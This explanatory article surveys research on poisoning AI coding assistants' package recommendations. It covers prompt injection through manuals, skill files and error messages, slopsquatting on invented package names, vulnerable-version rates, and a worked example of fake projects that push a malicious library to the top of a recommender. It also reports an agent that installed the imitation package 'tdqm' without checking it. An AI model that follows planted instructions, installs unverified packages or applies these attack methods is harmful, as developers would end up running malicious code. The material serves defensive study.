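# Poisoning AI recommendations of software packages and security fixes

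## How a tool comes to recommend a package

Programmers build most software out of packages, which are bundles of code that other people have written and published. The packages a program needs to run are its dependencies. Developers used to pick dependencies themselves, from experience, a web search or a colleague's advice. AI coding assistants now make many of these choices. They name the package, often choose its version, and in many cases install it. Poisoning an AI recommendation means influencing what the assistant learned, or what it reads while working, so that it recommends a package, a version or a piece of code that serves the attacker.

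Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, cite a 2025 survey by the programmers' forum Stack Overflow in which 84% of developers used or planned to use AI coding tools and 51% of professionals used them daily. It is less clear how often these tools make dependency decisions. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, counted 53,277 dependency changes in 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) written by AI agents, and 45% of those changes added a dependency. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found in related data that only 1.3% of 26,760 agent pull requests added a new dependency, though 29.5% imported a library. The figures differ partly because Singla and colleagues counted each dependency change rather than each pull request, and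 a single pull request that sets up a new project can add dozens of dependencies.

### From the alert to the suggestion

A request to "replace this vulnerable library" usually starts with an alert. A project lists its dependencies in a manifest, a file such as package.json for JavaScript or requirements.txt for Python. Software composition analysis is the practice of scanning that list for problems. IBM's *What is software composition analysis (SCA)?* describes a tool that inventories a program's components, compares them with databases of known vulnerabilities and produces a report. Most entries in those databases carry a number from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue with one record for each flaw, according to OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)*.

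A fixed rule can handle the simple cases. GitHub's *Dependabot security updates* describes how Dependabot, the code-hosting site's update bot, looks for the lowest version that contains the patch, checks whether the upgrade fits the project's other dependencies, and opens a pull request. This process involves very little judgement that an attacker could influence. In April 2026, GitHub began letting users assign Dependabot's alerts to the AI agents Copilot, Claude and Codex, as *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation* (2026) announced. The agent reads the security advisory, looks at how the project uses the library, drafts a fix and tries to repair any tests that the update breaks. The model has to make choices in the cases for which GitHub suggests using an agent, which are upgrades that need code changes and dependencies that contain malware and have no patched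 release. In the second case, the agent can go back to the last known safe version.

A tool chooses a package partly from its model's weights, the numbers set in training. Wang and colleagues point out that a model working from weights alone infers a version from patterns in old text, with no live vulnerability database and no way to check that the release is current or even installable. Training can also leave a model with a very strong preference for one package. In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) gave two models the beginning of a line of code that imports a machine learning package and had each complete it 100 times. DeepSeek-v3 wrote "sklearn" every time, and GPT-4o wrote it 89 times. Programmers use that name in their code, but the package they should install is scikit-learn. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, report that an obsolete placeholder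 package named "sklearn" still gets about 1.7 million downloads a month from developers who meant to install the real one. The placeholder is harmless, but its download count indicates how many installs a slightly wrong name can attract. Twist and Zhang found that agents chose from a more varied set of libraries, so the preference for one package may be weaker when a model works inside a real project.

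Many tools give the model new text to use alongside what it learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component finds documents that resemble the request, such as pages of a library's manual, and the model writes its answer using the request and those documents. For "replace this vulnerable library", the search might return a migration guide, a forum thread and the README (introductory file) of a candidate replacement. Everything the model reads for one answer is called its context.

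The context also includes instruction files, such as skills, rules files and lists of project conventions, which an agent loads as guidance in every session. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust Me, Import This* that these files commonly state preferred frameworks and libraries, and that they keep shaping answers long after someone installed them. Some assistants also load a memory of notes from earlier sessions. An agent working in a repository also reads its README, its manifest, its error messages and the results of any tools it runs. GitHub (2026) released one such tool in preview in May. When the developer asks, the agent uses it to check the dependencies it has just added against GitHub's advisory database, and gets back the affected packages and fixed versions.

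The package name can appear in several parts of the tool's answer. The code may contain an import statement, the accompanying text may include an install command, and the agent may edit the manifest directly.

Several kinds of security tool make such choices or supply information for them, and an attacker can target any of these tools. Dependency scanners propose fixes for the problems they find. Update bots open pull requests. AI code reviewers comment on a proposed change before a person merges it. AI malware scanners read a package's code and assess whether it is malicious. Fix tools go further. The one described in GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) explores the project's files, writes a fix, reruns the original scan and opens a pull request once the alert has closed. The rerun tests only whether the original problem is gone, so it doesn't show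 that the fix is safe. General coding assistants also count when developers use them for any of this work.

### From the suggestion to running code

Once the name is in the manifest or an install command, a package manager looks it up in a registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, and downloads the files. It may then write a lockfile. According to npm's *package-lock.json* documentation, this file records the exact version of every package in the tree, the address each one came from and a checksum, which is a short fingerprint of the contents. Colleagues and build servers can then install exactly the same files. But if the first developer accepted a malicious package, everyone who installs from the lockfile gets it too, and its checksum matches.

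Installing a package can be enough to run its code. According to *Secure installs*, in the documentation for Python's package manager pip, pip by default doesn't check for remote tampering and runs arbitrary code from the packages it fetches. The risk comes from source distributions, which pip builds on the user's machine by running the package's own scripts. Users can accept only prebuilt files and require checksums, but both options are off by default. A pip security notice of July 2026, archived by Openwall (2026), still treats installing source distributions from an untrusted index as unsafe for this reason.

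Older descriptions of the JavaScript package manager npm, including many that coding models learned from, are written on the assumption that a dependency's install scripts run automatically. Since version 12, released in July 2026, they run only if the project explicitly allows them, as GitHub announced in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). Blocking install scripts doesn't stop malicious code that runs when the developer uses the package. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a package that had no install script. It imitated a legitimate data-structure library and kept its loader inside the function that adds an item, so the harmful code started when the victim's program first used the library. The security firm Checkmarx interpreted this as attackers adapting to npm's new rule.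 The timing fits only loosely, since someone uploaded the package on June 18, before version 12 was released, though GitHub announced the new defaults that same month.

### Where an attacker can write

Most of the path lies open to people with no special access. The table follows it from training to installation.

| Point on the path | What the attacker writes | Access it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Code or text that ends up in training data | A public page or repository that the model's developer collects, or a contribution to a smaller dataset used for fine-tuning |
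| Retrieved documents | A manual page, forum answer or README | An account on a site that the search component indexes |
| Instruction files and memory | A skill, rules file or template, or text that the assistant stores | A marketplace listing, a shared repository or an accepted pull request |
| Project files | Setup instructions, dependency lists, build files | A pull request, or a project that the victim copies |
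| Inputs of security tools | Package code and descriptions, comments, issue reports | Often just an account on a registry or code-hosting site |
| Registry | The package itself | A registry account |

The first row describes data poisoning, which means planting material in a model's training data to change its later behaviour. The attacker acts long before the victim's request and cannot control which material the model's developer keeps. The attacks in the middle rows leave the model's weights unchanged and alter its context instead. If the planted text contains instructions, and the model reads them while working for someone else, the attack is an indirect prompt injection. A false statement in a manual ("this library has been superseded by that one") can have the same effect without giving any instructions, so not every attack through the context is an indirect prompt injection. *Adversarial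 Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, defines the wider vocabulary.

Prompt injection ranks first for the third year running in the August 2026 list of language-model risks from the security foundation OWASP. Practitioners ranked it first despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

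In Bagmar and Saraf's example of the project-files row, the attacker edits only documentation and setup files, without breaking into PyPI, accessing the developer's computer or putting malicious code in the repository. The edited text directs the agent to a different package index, an old version with a known flaw, or a wrong but plausible package name. In one scenario, the agent runs the program, reads the wrong name in an error message and treats the message as advice on what to install.

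An attacker can also exploit recommendations without writing any text to influence them. Models sometimes invent package names, and in slopsquatting, an attacker registers an invented name and waits for a model to recommend it to another developer. This attack involves only the last row of the table.

### Two layers of trust

Ye and colleagues describe the weakness as a dual trust chain, in which the model relies on the documents it retrieves and the developer relies on the model. The first link arises because a model receives its instructions and reference material as one stream of text and has no dependable way to tell them apart. Filtering out everything that looks like an instruction would make the tool much less useful, because legitimate manuals are full of instructions.

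The second link depends on what developers do, and the evidence for it is thinner. Ye and colleagues assume that victims paste the suggested code, install whatever is missing and run it without inspection. Liu and colleagues make the milder assumption that developers, though not careless, do not look up every package in the official registry. Both assumptions are believable, but neither study measured them.

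Agents leave people less opportunity to check a package before it is installed. Bagmar and Saraf argue that people were protected in the past largely by accident, because they paused briefly before pressing enter and might notice a misspelled name or an odd web address. An agent that approves its own commands has no such pause. They also describe an agent that installed "tdqm", a known imitation of the progress-bar package tqdm, when it had not been asked to check anything. Asked afterwards whether it had verified the package, it listed in full the checks it had skipped. The model therefore had the relevant knowledge, but nothing in the setup prompted it to use that knowledge before the install.

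### Three results and the checks they need

An attacker who controls the recommendation can make the tool recommend a malicious package, a vulnerable version or an insecure alternative. A defence against one of these can be useless against the others.

A malicious package is one that somebody wrote or altered to harm whoever installs it. A vulnerability database may not list it, especially if it is new, and its presence in the registry proves only that someone registered it. It is more useful to check whether the package is the one the developer meant, whether it came from the expected index, and what its code does. Bagmar and Saraf treat the first two as separate properties, "intended" and "authentic", because a name check alone would miss a correctly named package from a hostile index, while a source check alone would miss an imitation on the official PyPI.

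A vulnerable version is a release of a legitimate package with a known, unintentional flaw. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that wrote working code but specified release 41.0.3 of Python's cryptography package, which installs normally and has seven known CVEs. Because the package's name and source are correct, only comparing the exact version with current advisories catches the problem. This check corresponds to Bagmar and Saraf's third property, "safe". Software composition analysis performs it, but usually after the version is in the manifest.

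Passing tests don't show that a dependency is free of known vulnerabilities. In Singla and colleagues' data, 2.46% of the dependencies that agents added or updated were at versions with a vulnerability already public at the time, compared with 1.64% for human authors. A patched version existed in about 87% of the agents' cases. The comparison is rough, since agents and humans may have been working on different tasks. No attacker was involved, so a vulnerable version promoted by an attacker would be one among a fair number that agents choose anyway.

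An insecure alternative is the hardest bad recommendation to catch. It is a package, setting or code pattern that works, has no malicious author and may have no CVE, but is less safe than what it replaces. Singla and colleagues propose a benchmark that includes a case of this type, in which a program must verify a digital signature. The safe answer uses an approved cryptography library, and home-made cryptography counts as a failure even if it works. A dependency scanner cannot flag the home-made version because there is no dependency to check, so a person or another tool has to read the code and determine what it is supposed to protect.

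### Measuring success

Researchers need a way to say how often an attack works. Liu and colleagues write the agent as a function of the instruction file and the request. The same form covers every entry point if the first argument is the whole context:

$$y = M(c, q)$$

Here $M$ is the model or agent, $c$ the context, $q$ the developer's request and $y$ the output. Let $\mathrm{Deps}(y)$ be the set of dependencies that appear in the output, and $t$ the attacker's target. The attack succeeds on a request if $t \in \mathrm{Deps}(y)$. The attack success rate is the average of this over a set of test requests $Q$:

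$$\mathrm{ASR}(c) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \Pr\big[\,t \in \mathrm{Deps}(M(c,q))\,\big]$$

The formula uses a probability because a model can answer the same request differently each time. If the target appears every time for 30 out of 100 requests, half the time for another 20 and never for the rest, the rate is 40%. Poisoned weights change $M$, and the attacks on documents and instruction files change $c$.

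For a malicious package, $t$ can be just a name, but for a vulnerable version it must include both a name and a version. For an insecure alternative, the test must also look at the code, since the target may not be a dependency. A model almost never produces a newly invented package name unless someone has steered it, so nearly the whole rate is due to the attacker. Models recommend vulnerable versions of popular libraries even without an attack, so the fair measure for those is the increase over the rate with a clean context.

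Nor is the rate the chance that a victim suffers harm. For that, the developer or the agent must also accept the recommendation, and the code must then run:

$$\Pr[\text{harm}] = \Pr[\text{recommended}] \times \Pr[\text{accepted} \mid \text{recommended}] \times \Pr[\text{harmful code runs} \mid \text{accepted}]$$

Most experiments measure only the first factor, and they define it differently. Ye and colleagues count a success only when the target appears in an import statement, and ignore mentions in comments or explanations. Liu and colleagues also count install commands and manifest entries. *Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026) reports separate rates for naming a non-existent package and for writing a command that would install it. Bagmar and Saraf check what is installed when the agent has finished, so their counts include acceptance by the agent, which the other three studies leave out.

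## Vulnerable versions and invented package names

Even without an attack, coding models recommend old package versions with published flaws and packages that don't exist. Anyone measuring the effect of a poisoning attack has to subtract these errors, and an attack that imitates them is hard to notice.

### Old versions of real packages

Wang and colleagues gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow that each involved at least one third-party Python library. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and seven open models. Each model answered every question in two modes. In inline mode, they instructed the model to write a version number in a comment beside each import. In manifest mode, the model wrote the code and a requirements.txt file, and often left out the version numbers.

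The researchers looked up each version in a February 2026 copy of OSV, an open database of vulnerabilities. In the inline mode, 36.70% to 55.70% of tasks, depending on the model, included at least one version with a known CVE, compared with 21.80% to 44.30% in the manifest mode. Among the vulnerable versions in the inline answers, 62.75% to 74.51% were rated critical or high severity, compared with 28.90% of all Python records in the database. That comparison is a little uneven because, if a version takes the rating of its worst flaw, a version with several flaws has more chances of a severe rating than a single record does.

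A typical developer would probably encounter fewer vulnerable versions than this. Wang and colleagues used only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, and they gave less popular libraries a comparable chance of being sampled. They also counted a task as exposed if any of its libraries had a vulnerability, even if the program didn't use the vulnerable part.

Missing versions complicate the manifest figures. When a model gave no version, the researchers assigned the newest release as of February 2026. GPT-5.4 specified a version for 95.18% of its library uses in the inline mode but only 6.45% in manifests, and 28.1% of its manifest tasks still had a known vulnerability. Most of that 28.1% therefore reflects vulnerabilities in the newest releases rather than in versions the model chose.

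Many of the vulnerable answers would also have failed before they could do damage. Only 7.6% to 26.3% of inline tasks both had a vulnerable version and passed the compatibility test, which required the packages to install and a type checker to find no mismatch between the code and its libraries. In the other tasks with a vulnerable version, the developer would often have hit an error and might then have picked another version.

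The 2.46% that Singla and colleagues found in real pull requests is a share of dependencies, so it isn't directly comparable with a share of tasks. In the same data, agents' dependency changes fixed 826 vulnerabilities and introduced 924 overall, while humans' changes fixed 1,975 and introduced 659. Agents' mistakes also took more work to repair. Reaching a patched release meant moving to a new major version, which often breaks existing code, in 36.8% of the agents' cases and 12.9% of the humans'.

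Wang and colleagues report a much worse result. For 95.11% of the vulnerable library versions, they found no release in the same major series that was free of known CVEs. Their test was stricter than that of Singla and colleagues, who looked for the first release that patched the flaw.

### Why the models agree on the same releases

The ten models come from different companies but tend to specify the same package versions. The web library `requests` has more than 50 releases, yet 75% of the models' inline version comments for it specified 2.31.0. For `djangorestframework`, a library for building web services, 73% specified 3.14.0. Both versions have known CVEs.

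These releases were already old at each model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. The median version in a model's answers came out 9 to 31 months before that cutoff. The gap was longest for Qwen3.5-397B, whose cutoff was January 2026 and whose median version dated from June 2023.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to how much text exists about each release. A version that has been out for years appears in far more tutorials, forum answers and dependency files than a recent one, so a model trained on that text is more likely to reproduce it. People have also had more time to find flaws in the older version. The researchers infer this explanation from the models' answers rather than by inspecting the training data, but it would explain why models from different companies show the same pattern.

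Depending on the model, between 72.27% and 91.37% of the CVEs in its chosen versions were public before its cutoff, so late disclosure doesn't explain most of the problem. The models could have learned about those flaws, but they didn't connect version numbers with their advisories when writing the code.

The study somewhat overstates the agreement between models. It lists django 6.0.1 as the vulnerable version specified most often, 400 times across all ten models. But that release came out in January 2026, after most of the models' cutoffs, and the study reports that GPT-5.4 never specified a version newer than its cutoff. The django figure must therefore come largely from the study's rule of assigning the newest release when a model gave no version, and the figure for flask 3.1.2 probably does too. The models did prefer requests 2.31.0 and djangorestframework 3.14.0.

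An attacker who wants victims to install requests 2.31.0 therefore needs to change few of the models' answers. Suppose a poisoned document raised the share of answers with that version from 75% to 95%. The attack success rate would be 95%, but the attack would have caused only 20 percentage points of it. A developer who later found the old version in a project would have no reason to suspect an attack, because models often specify it even without one.

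### Safety instructions and supplied versions

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a different prompt would help. They repeated the inline test with an instruction to avoid versions with known CVEs, and then with a list of which version to use for each library. The list contained the newest release with no known CVE or, for the 8.67% of libraries without such a release, generally the one with the fewest known CVEs. The table gives the percentage of tasks with at least one vulnerable version.

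| Model | Manifest | Inline | Inline, safety instruction | Inline, versions supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.1 | 46.2 | 44.0 | 10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.8 | 50.5 | 54.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.6 | 50.7 | 51.9 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 23.2 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 25.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.6 | 55.7 | 54.9 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 36.9 | 50.4 | 49.4 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 36.9 | 51.7 | 50.8 | 17.0 |
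| Qwen3-30B | 44.3 | 36.7 | 36.8 | 23.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 30.6 | 52.1 | 50.2 | 19.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 21.8 | 51.7 | 49.9 | 27.6 |

The safety instruction lowered exposure by at most 2.2 points, and exposure rose for four models. Each model answered each question only once, so the smaller changes may be due to chance. Telling a model to avoid vulnerable versions doesn't give it the information it needs to recognise them.

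Supplying the versions cut exposure to between 10.9% and 27.6%. Some of the remaining exposure came from libraries with no clean release, and some from libraries the models added that weren't on the list. The supplied versions usually made the code work better too. On a separate set of tasks with automatic tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 7.32% with its own versions and 45.87% with the supplied ones, but GPT-5.4 fell from 48.62% to 46.67%. Adding extracts from each library's documentation made little further difference to exposure.

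The models followed the list closely enough for it to work, and they would presumably follow a false list too.

### Agents that look up the version

The models in that study answered from memory in a single reply. Coding agents can run commands, which changes the result considerably. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave two agents 60 tasks across six package systems and ran each task three times. Each task was to implement a feature, with no mention of dependencies. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 29% of valid runs, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%.

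On PyPI and npm, neither agent declared an outdated version in any run. The agents mostly added packages with commands such as npm install, which fetch the newest release unless they specify a version. In GitHub Actions, an automation service, configuration files refer to reusable steps by a version tag, and no install command fills in the tag. Both agents wrote the tags from memory and declared outdated versions in all 60 runs. For Java packages from the Maven registry, Opus checked the registry in 24 of 30 runs and declared an outdated version in 6. DeepSeek checked in 14 and declared an outdated version in 19.

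Outdated versions aren't necessarily vulnerable, so these percentages don't directly measure exposure to CVEs. The npm result also rests on only 17 runs. Still, Sharma and colleagues give good reason to doubt that Wang and colleagues' figures apply to agents that install packages by command. However, Twist and Zhang found that in real projects, 75.0% of agents' pull requests that added a new dependency specified a version.

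A model that looks up a package's versions may still choose an older one. In one run, DeepSeek saw the newest release of a MySQL connector but chose an older one "for predictability". Always taking the newest release is also risky, because it could be a malicious one published an hour earlier.

### How slopsquatting works

Models invent version numbers as well as choosing old ones. In the inline answers that Wang and colleagues studied, 11.23% of library uses had a version that matched no published release. Most of these versions followed the library's numbering style but had never existed. An attacker can't do much with them because only a package's maintainers can publish releases under its name, so the install fails. An invented package name is more dangerous because a stranger can often register it.

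Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word "slopsquatting" for this attack and Andrew Nesbitt popularised it, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). The attacker sends many ordinary programming requests to the models that developers use, collects the package names in the answers and keeps the ones that aren't in the registry. The attacker then publishes a malicious package under one of those names and waits for a developer to make a similar request, get the same name from the model and install the package. Once the package is published, checking that its name exists in the registry no longer helps.

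The attacker never has to contact the victim or alter the model. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, points out that anyone with an email address can register a package on PyPI or npm, and that neither registry reviews first uploads. Collecting the invented names is cheap. Churilov's collection covered almost 200,000 model answers and cost about $1,160.

Invented package names tend to be plausible because models build them from familiar parts. *Slopsquatting*, Park's report for the security company Trend Micro, describes models that join two common fragments into a new name or use a name from JavaScript in Python. Models did this most often when requests combined several new or obscure libraries.

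### How often models invent names

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, made the first large measurement of how often models invent package names. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked the package names against lists from the two registries. The commercial models, all from the GPT series, invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and the open models invented 21.7%. Together, the models invented 205,474 different names.

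A name that a model produces only once is of little use to an attacker. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each of them ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker can therefore find the reliable names by repeating the request. However, 81% of the invented names came from only one model, so an attack using one of them would reach only that model's users.

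Churilov, an independent researcher, sent the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and got 199,840 answers, or generations. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, gives these rates:

| Model | Invented share of package mentions (%) | Generations with an invented name (%) | Generations with no usable code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 2.34 | 1.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 2.75 | 18.77 |
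| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 3.39 | 8.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 2.66 | 1.97 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 2.15 | 31.51 |

GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per mention but the lowest per generation, mainly because it returned no usable code for nearly a third of the prompts. DeepSeek, the only open model, did no worse than the others, so the large 2024 gap between open and commercial models has closed among the leading ones.

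Small models still invent many package names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models, some of them very small, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. One small model invented 48,330 of the 100,896 packages it named.

The lowest rate in 2026 is almost the same as the lowest in 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo invented 3.59% of the packages it named. This is weak evidence that models haven't improved, because the two studies collected package names differently. Churilov took them from install commands and import statements, while Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the model which packages the code needed. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so newer models may have trained on them, which would make their rates misleadingly low.

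Churilov's models also worked without tools, and newer models have since come out. An agent that can search the web or try an install might notice that a package is missing. Park ran coding agents on ten tasks and found about half as many invented names as plain models had produced. An agent that checked names against live sources produced fewer still. But Park had picked the ten tasks on which the plain models did worst, so rerunning the plain models might have produced some of the same improvement.

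All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. A malicious package under one of these names could reach users of four companies' models. Attackers can't register some of the names, because four of the npm names use a prefix that belongs to an organisation and PyPI blocks certain names. More than half of the 104 differ by a single character from the name of a real package, so defences against ordinary misspellings may catch some of them.

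### Why the earlier figures were too high

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported that models invented package names at rates of 4.62% to 6.10%, and listed 127 names as invented by all five models. The largest error came from counting many correct import names as inventions, because a library's import name can differ from its package name, as sklearn does from scikit-learn. Import names accounted for 189 of the 296 mentions that Churilov later removed for Claude Haiku 4.5.

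The earlier versions also relied on package lists from 2025, so they wrongly counted packages published after the lists but before the experiment as invented. For the new version, Churilov checked each name against the live registries by two methods and in two rounds, then compared the package's creation date with the time of the model's answer. The rates of invented names fell by about a fifth for every model.

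The figure of 127 also did not match the stored data, which gave 139 names under the old method. The corrected count is 104. Decisions about what counts as a package can matter more than differences between models. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* would have reported a Python rate of 32.3% instead of 24.7% if it had counted modules that come with Python itself.

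The new method misses invented names that attackers had already registered, because it treats a name as real if any package existed under it before the model's answer. If an attacker had registered an invented name in 2025, the method would count the model's mention of it in April 2026 as correct, unless a registry had since identified the package as malware.

### Who registers the names

On April 29, 2026, Churilov sent the list of shared names privately to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket. The next day, the list went into a public repository by mistake and stayed there until November 7. Churilov used the accident to test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them.

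The comparison group consisted of names that exactly four of the five models had invented and that Churilov had never published. The main test compared published and unpublished names of similar length and frequency. None of the 87 published names were registered, while 2 of the 101 unpublished names were. The difference in registration rates, published minus unpublished, was −2.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.9 to +2.5.

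Publication therefore had no large effect, but a modest one could have gone unnoticed. With groups of this size, the test was likely to detect a rise from 1% only if it reached about 10.5%. The interval is still consistent with registrations tripling from 1% to 3%. It's also unclear how many people saw the list. Churilov knows of one public copy of the repository and 20 downloads of one archive. Attackers can also get invented names by querying the models directly, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much these names interest attackers in general.

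People registered 25 of the collection's 2,282 invented names (1.1%) within about six months. Only one of the 25 packages is known to have contained malware, and npm removed it. Two others were empty. The remaining 22 contain files that Churilov didn't inspect, and researchers may have registered some of them to keep the names from attackers.

The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI, even after the registries had removed the malicious packages. A harmless placeholder now occupies each of the 13 npm names. The original attackers may not have got the names from a model, since they could have chosen them to fool people.

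### A rough estimate of the risk

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a model names a package that didn't exist when it answered but that someone registered soon afterwards. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 2.34% of generations contained an invented name, and people later registered 25 of the 2,282 names:

$$0.0234 \times \frac{25}{2282} \approx 0.00026 \approx \frac{1}{3900}$$

That is about 1 in 3,900 generations. The other models' rates range from 1 in 2,700 to 1 in 4,200, with an average of about 1 in 3,400.

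The estimate assumes that models mention the registered names as often as the other invented names. An attacker would choose names that come up often, which would make the true figure higher. The figure would be lower if the people registering names picked rare ones. The estimate also assumes that each affected generation contains one invented name, though some contain several.

Most of these registrations may be harmless. If we count only the one package known to have contained malware, the figure for Haiku falls to about 1 in 98,000. That is probably too low, given the 22 packages that nobody inspected for the study and the names that attackers had claimed before April. Neither figure measures the chance of harm, since a developer must still install the package and its code must run. But at 1 in 3,900, a million similar requests would produce about 260 answers that name a package someone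 has since registered.

### An invented name that spread by copying

Slopsquatting normally works only if a model repeatedly invents the same package name. In one case, the model had to invent the name only once because people copied it into other projects. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido found the name, react-codeshift, in the instructions of 237 GitHub repositories, although nobody had ever published a package under it. It combines the names of two real tools for rewriting code automatically, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen registered the name on January 14, 2026, and the package is now a harmless placeholder.

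Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces the name react-codeshift to a single change in one repository on October 17, 2025. The change added 47 AI-written instruction files, or skills, with no sign that a person had reviewed them. At least two of the skills told the agent to run react-codeshift through npx, a command that downloads an npm package if necessary and immediately runs it. Other people then copied the repository. About 100 of the 237 repositories were direct copies with the file in its original place, one user had put it into more than 30 projects, and another person had translated it into Japanese. None of the repositories was a major project.

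The placeholder had about 74 downloads on its first day, which is normal because registry mirrors and security scanners fetch every new package. Downloads usually then drop to zero, but this package kept getting between one and four a day, which Eriksen attributes to agents following the skill. That seems likely, but the published counts cover only five further days and don't identify who downloaded the package. If an attacker had registered the name first, those downloads would have delivered the attacker's code.

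Criminals may already be using names of this kind on a larger scale. In August 2026, *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) reported a campaign that put nearly 800 malicious packages on npm in 48 hours. The packages had plausible names like those models invent, and they installed a remote-control program and a data stealer. A plausible name can fool a person too, so the names alone don't prove that the attackers took them from a model. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that researchers have shown that attacks using invented names work against popular AI assistants.

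Liu and colleagues distinguish between a package name that a model invents by accident and one that an attacker chooses and gets the model to recommend. Someone who finds an unregistered name in an instruction file can't tell from the name which kind it is. The 237 repositories would have looked the same if an attacker had written react-codeshift into the original skill on purpose. Eriksen could trace the name to its source only because the repository had kept its history.

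## Poisoned training data

Slopsquatting depends on names that a model invents. An attacker who plants material in the training data can try to choose the name instead. Researchers have tested this directly on conventional library recommenders, which suggest packages by comparing one project with others. They have also poisoned language models to make them write insecure code, but the evidence that poisoning can change which packages these models recommend is indirect.

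### Recommenders that compare projects

A conventional library recommender looks at the packages a project already uses, finds other projects that use similar ones, and suggests packages from those projects that this one lacks. Online shops use the same technique, called collaborative filtering, to recommend products that similar customers bought. LibRec (2013) was an early recommender of this kind for software libraries, and CrossRec (2020) is a more accurate successor. According to *Dealing with Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems for Third-party Libraries* (2023), both tend to favour libraries that are already popular. They never suggest a library that nobody uses, so an attacker who wants one recommended has to create projects that use it.

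A simplified recommender shows how few fake projects this can take. Let $P$ be the set of packages in the developer's project and $p$ the set in some other project. The recommender measures their overlap, $w(p)$, as the number of packages they share divided by the number of different packages in the two together. It takes the $k$ projects with the largest overlap, called $N$, and scores each candidate package $x$ by the share of the total weight that comes from projects using $x$:

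$$w(p)=\frac{|P\cap p|}{|P\cup p|},\qquad s(x)=\frac{\sum_{p\in N,\;x\in p} w(p)}{\sum_{p\in N} w(p)}$$

Suppose the developer's project uses A, B and C, and the recommender bases its recommendations on the four nearest projects. Three of them use A, B and L, and the fourth uses A, B and D. Each has an overlap of 0.5 with the developer's project, because the two projects use four different packages between them and share two. L scores 1.5/2 = 0.75 and ranks first.

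An attacker who wants to promote a malicious library M now publishes two fake projects that contain A, B, C and M. Each shares three packages out of four with the developer's project, which gives an overlap of 0.75, and together they displace two of the real neighbours. If both remaining real neighbours use L, the scores become:

$$s(M)=\frac{0.75+0.75}{0.75+0.75+0.5+0.5}=0.6,\qquad s(L)=\frac{0.5+0.5}{2.5}=0.4$$

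With only one fake project, M would have scored 0.33 and L at least 0.44, so M would not have ranked first. A wrong guess about the developer's packages would also have made the attack fail. Fake projects with A, B, D and M would have overlapped with the developer's project by only 0.4, and real projects would have kept all four places. The calculation doesn't use the total number of projects, so two fakes can work even in a very large dataset if few real projects are more similar to the developer's than the fakes are.

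Nguyen, Di Ruscio and colleagues ran this kind of attack on LibRec and CrossRec in *On the Resilience of Third-party Library Recommender Systems* (2021). The details here come from co-author Di Sipio's doctoral thesis, *Conceptualization and Development of ML-based Recommender Systems for Software Engineering*. The dataset held 1,200 GitHub projects and 13,497 libraries. Each fake project contained the attacker's library and a few "fillers" drawn at random from the most popular libraries. Popular fillers address the guessing problem because a project made of them resembles many real projects.

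The researchers measured the hit ratio, the share of test projects for which the attacker's library appeared among the top ten suggestions. The thesis repeats some cells in its LibRec results, apparently by mistake, but the results for six fillers look sound. The table gives these results as percentages.

| Neighbours consulted | LibRec, 5% fake projects | LibRec, 10% fake projects | CrossRec, 5% fake projects | CrossRec, 10% fake projects |
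|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.7 | 24.0 | 14.5 | 26.7 |
| 10 | 27.3 | 41.8 | 16.5 | 34.8 |
| 15 | 30.7 | 50.5 | 18.8 | 42.7 |
| 20 | 31.6 | 54.7 | 20.7 | 45.7 |

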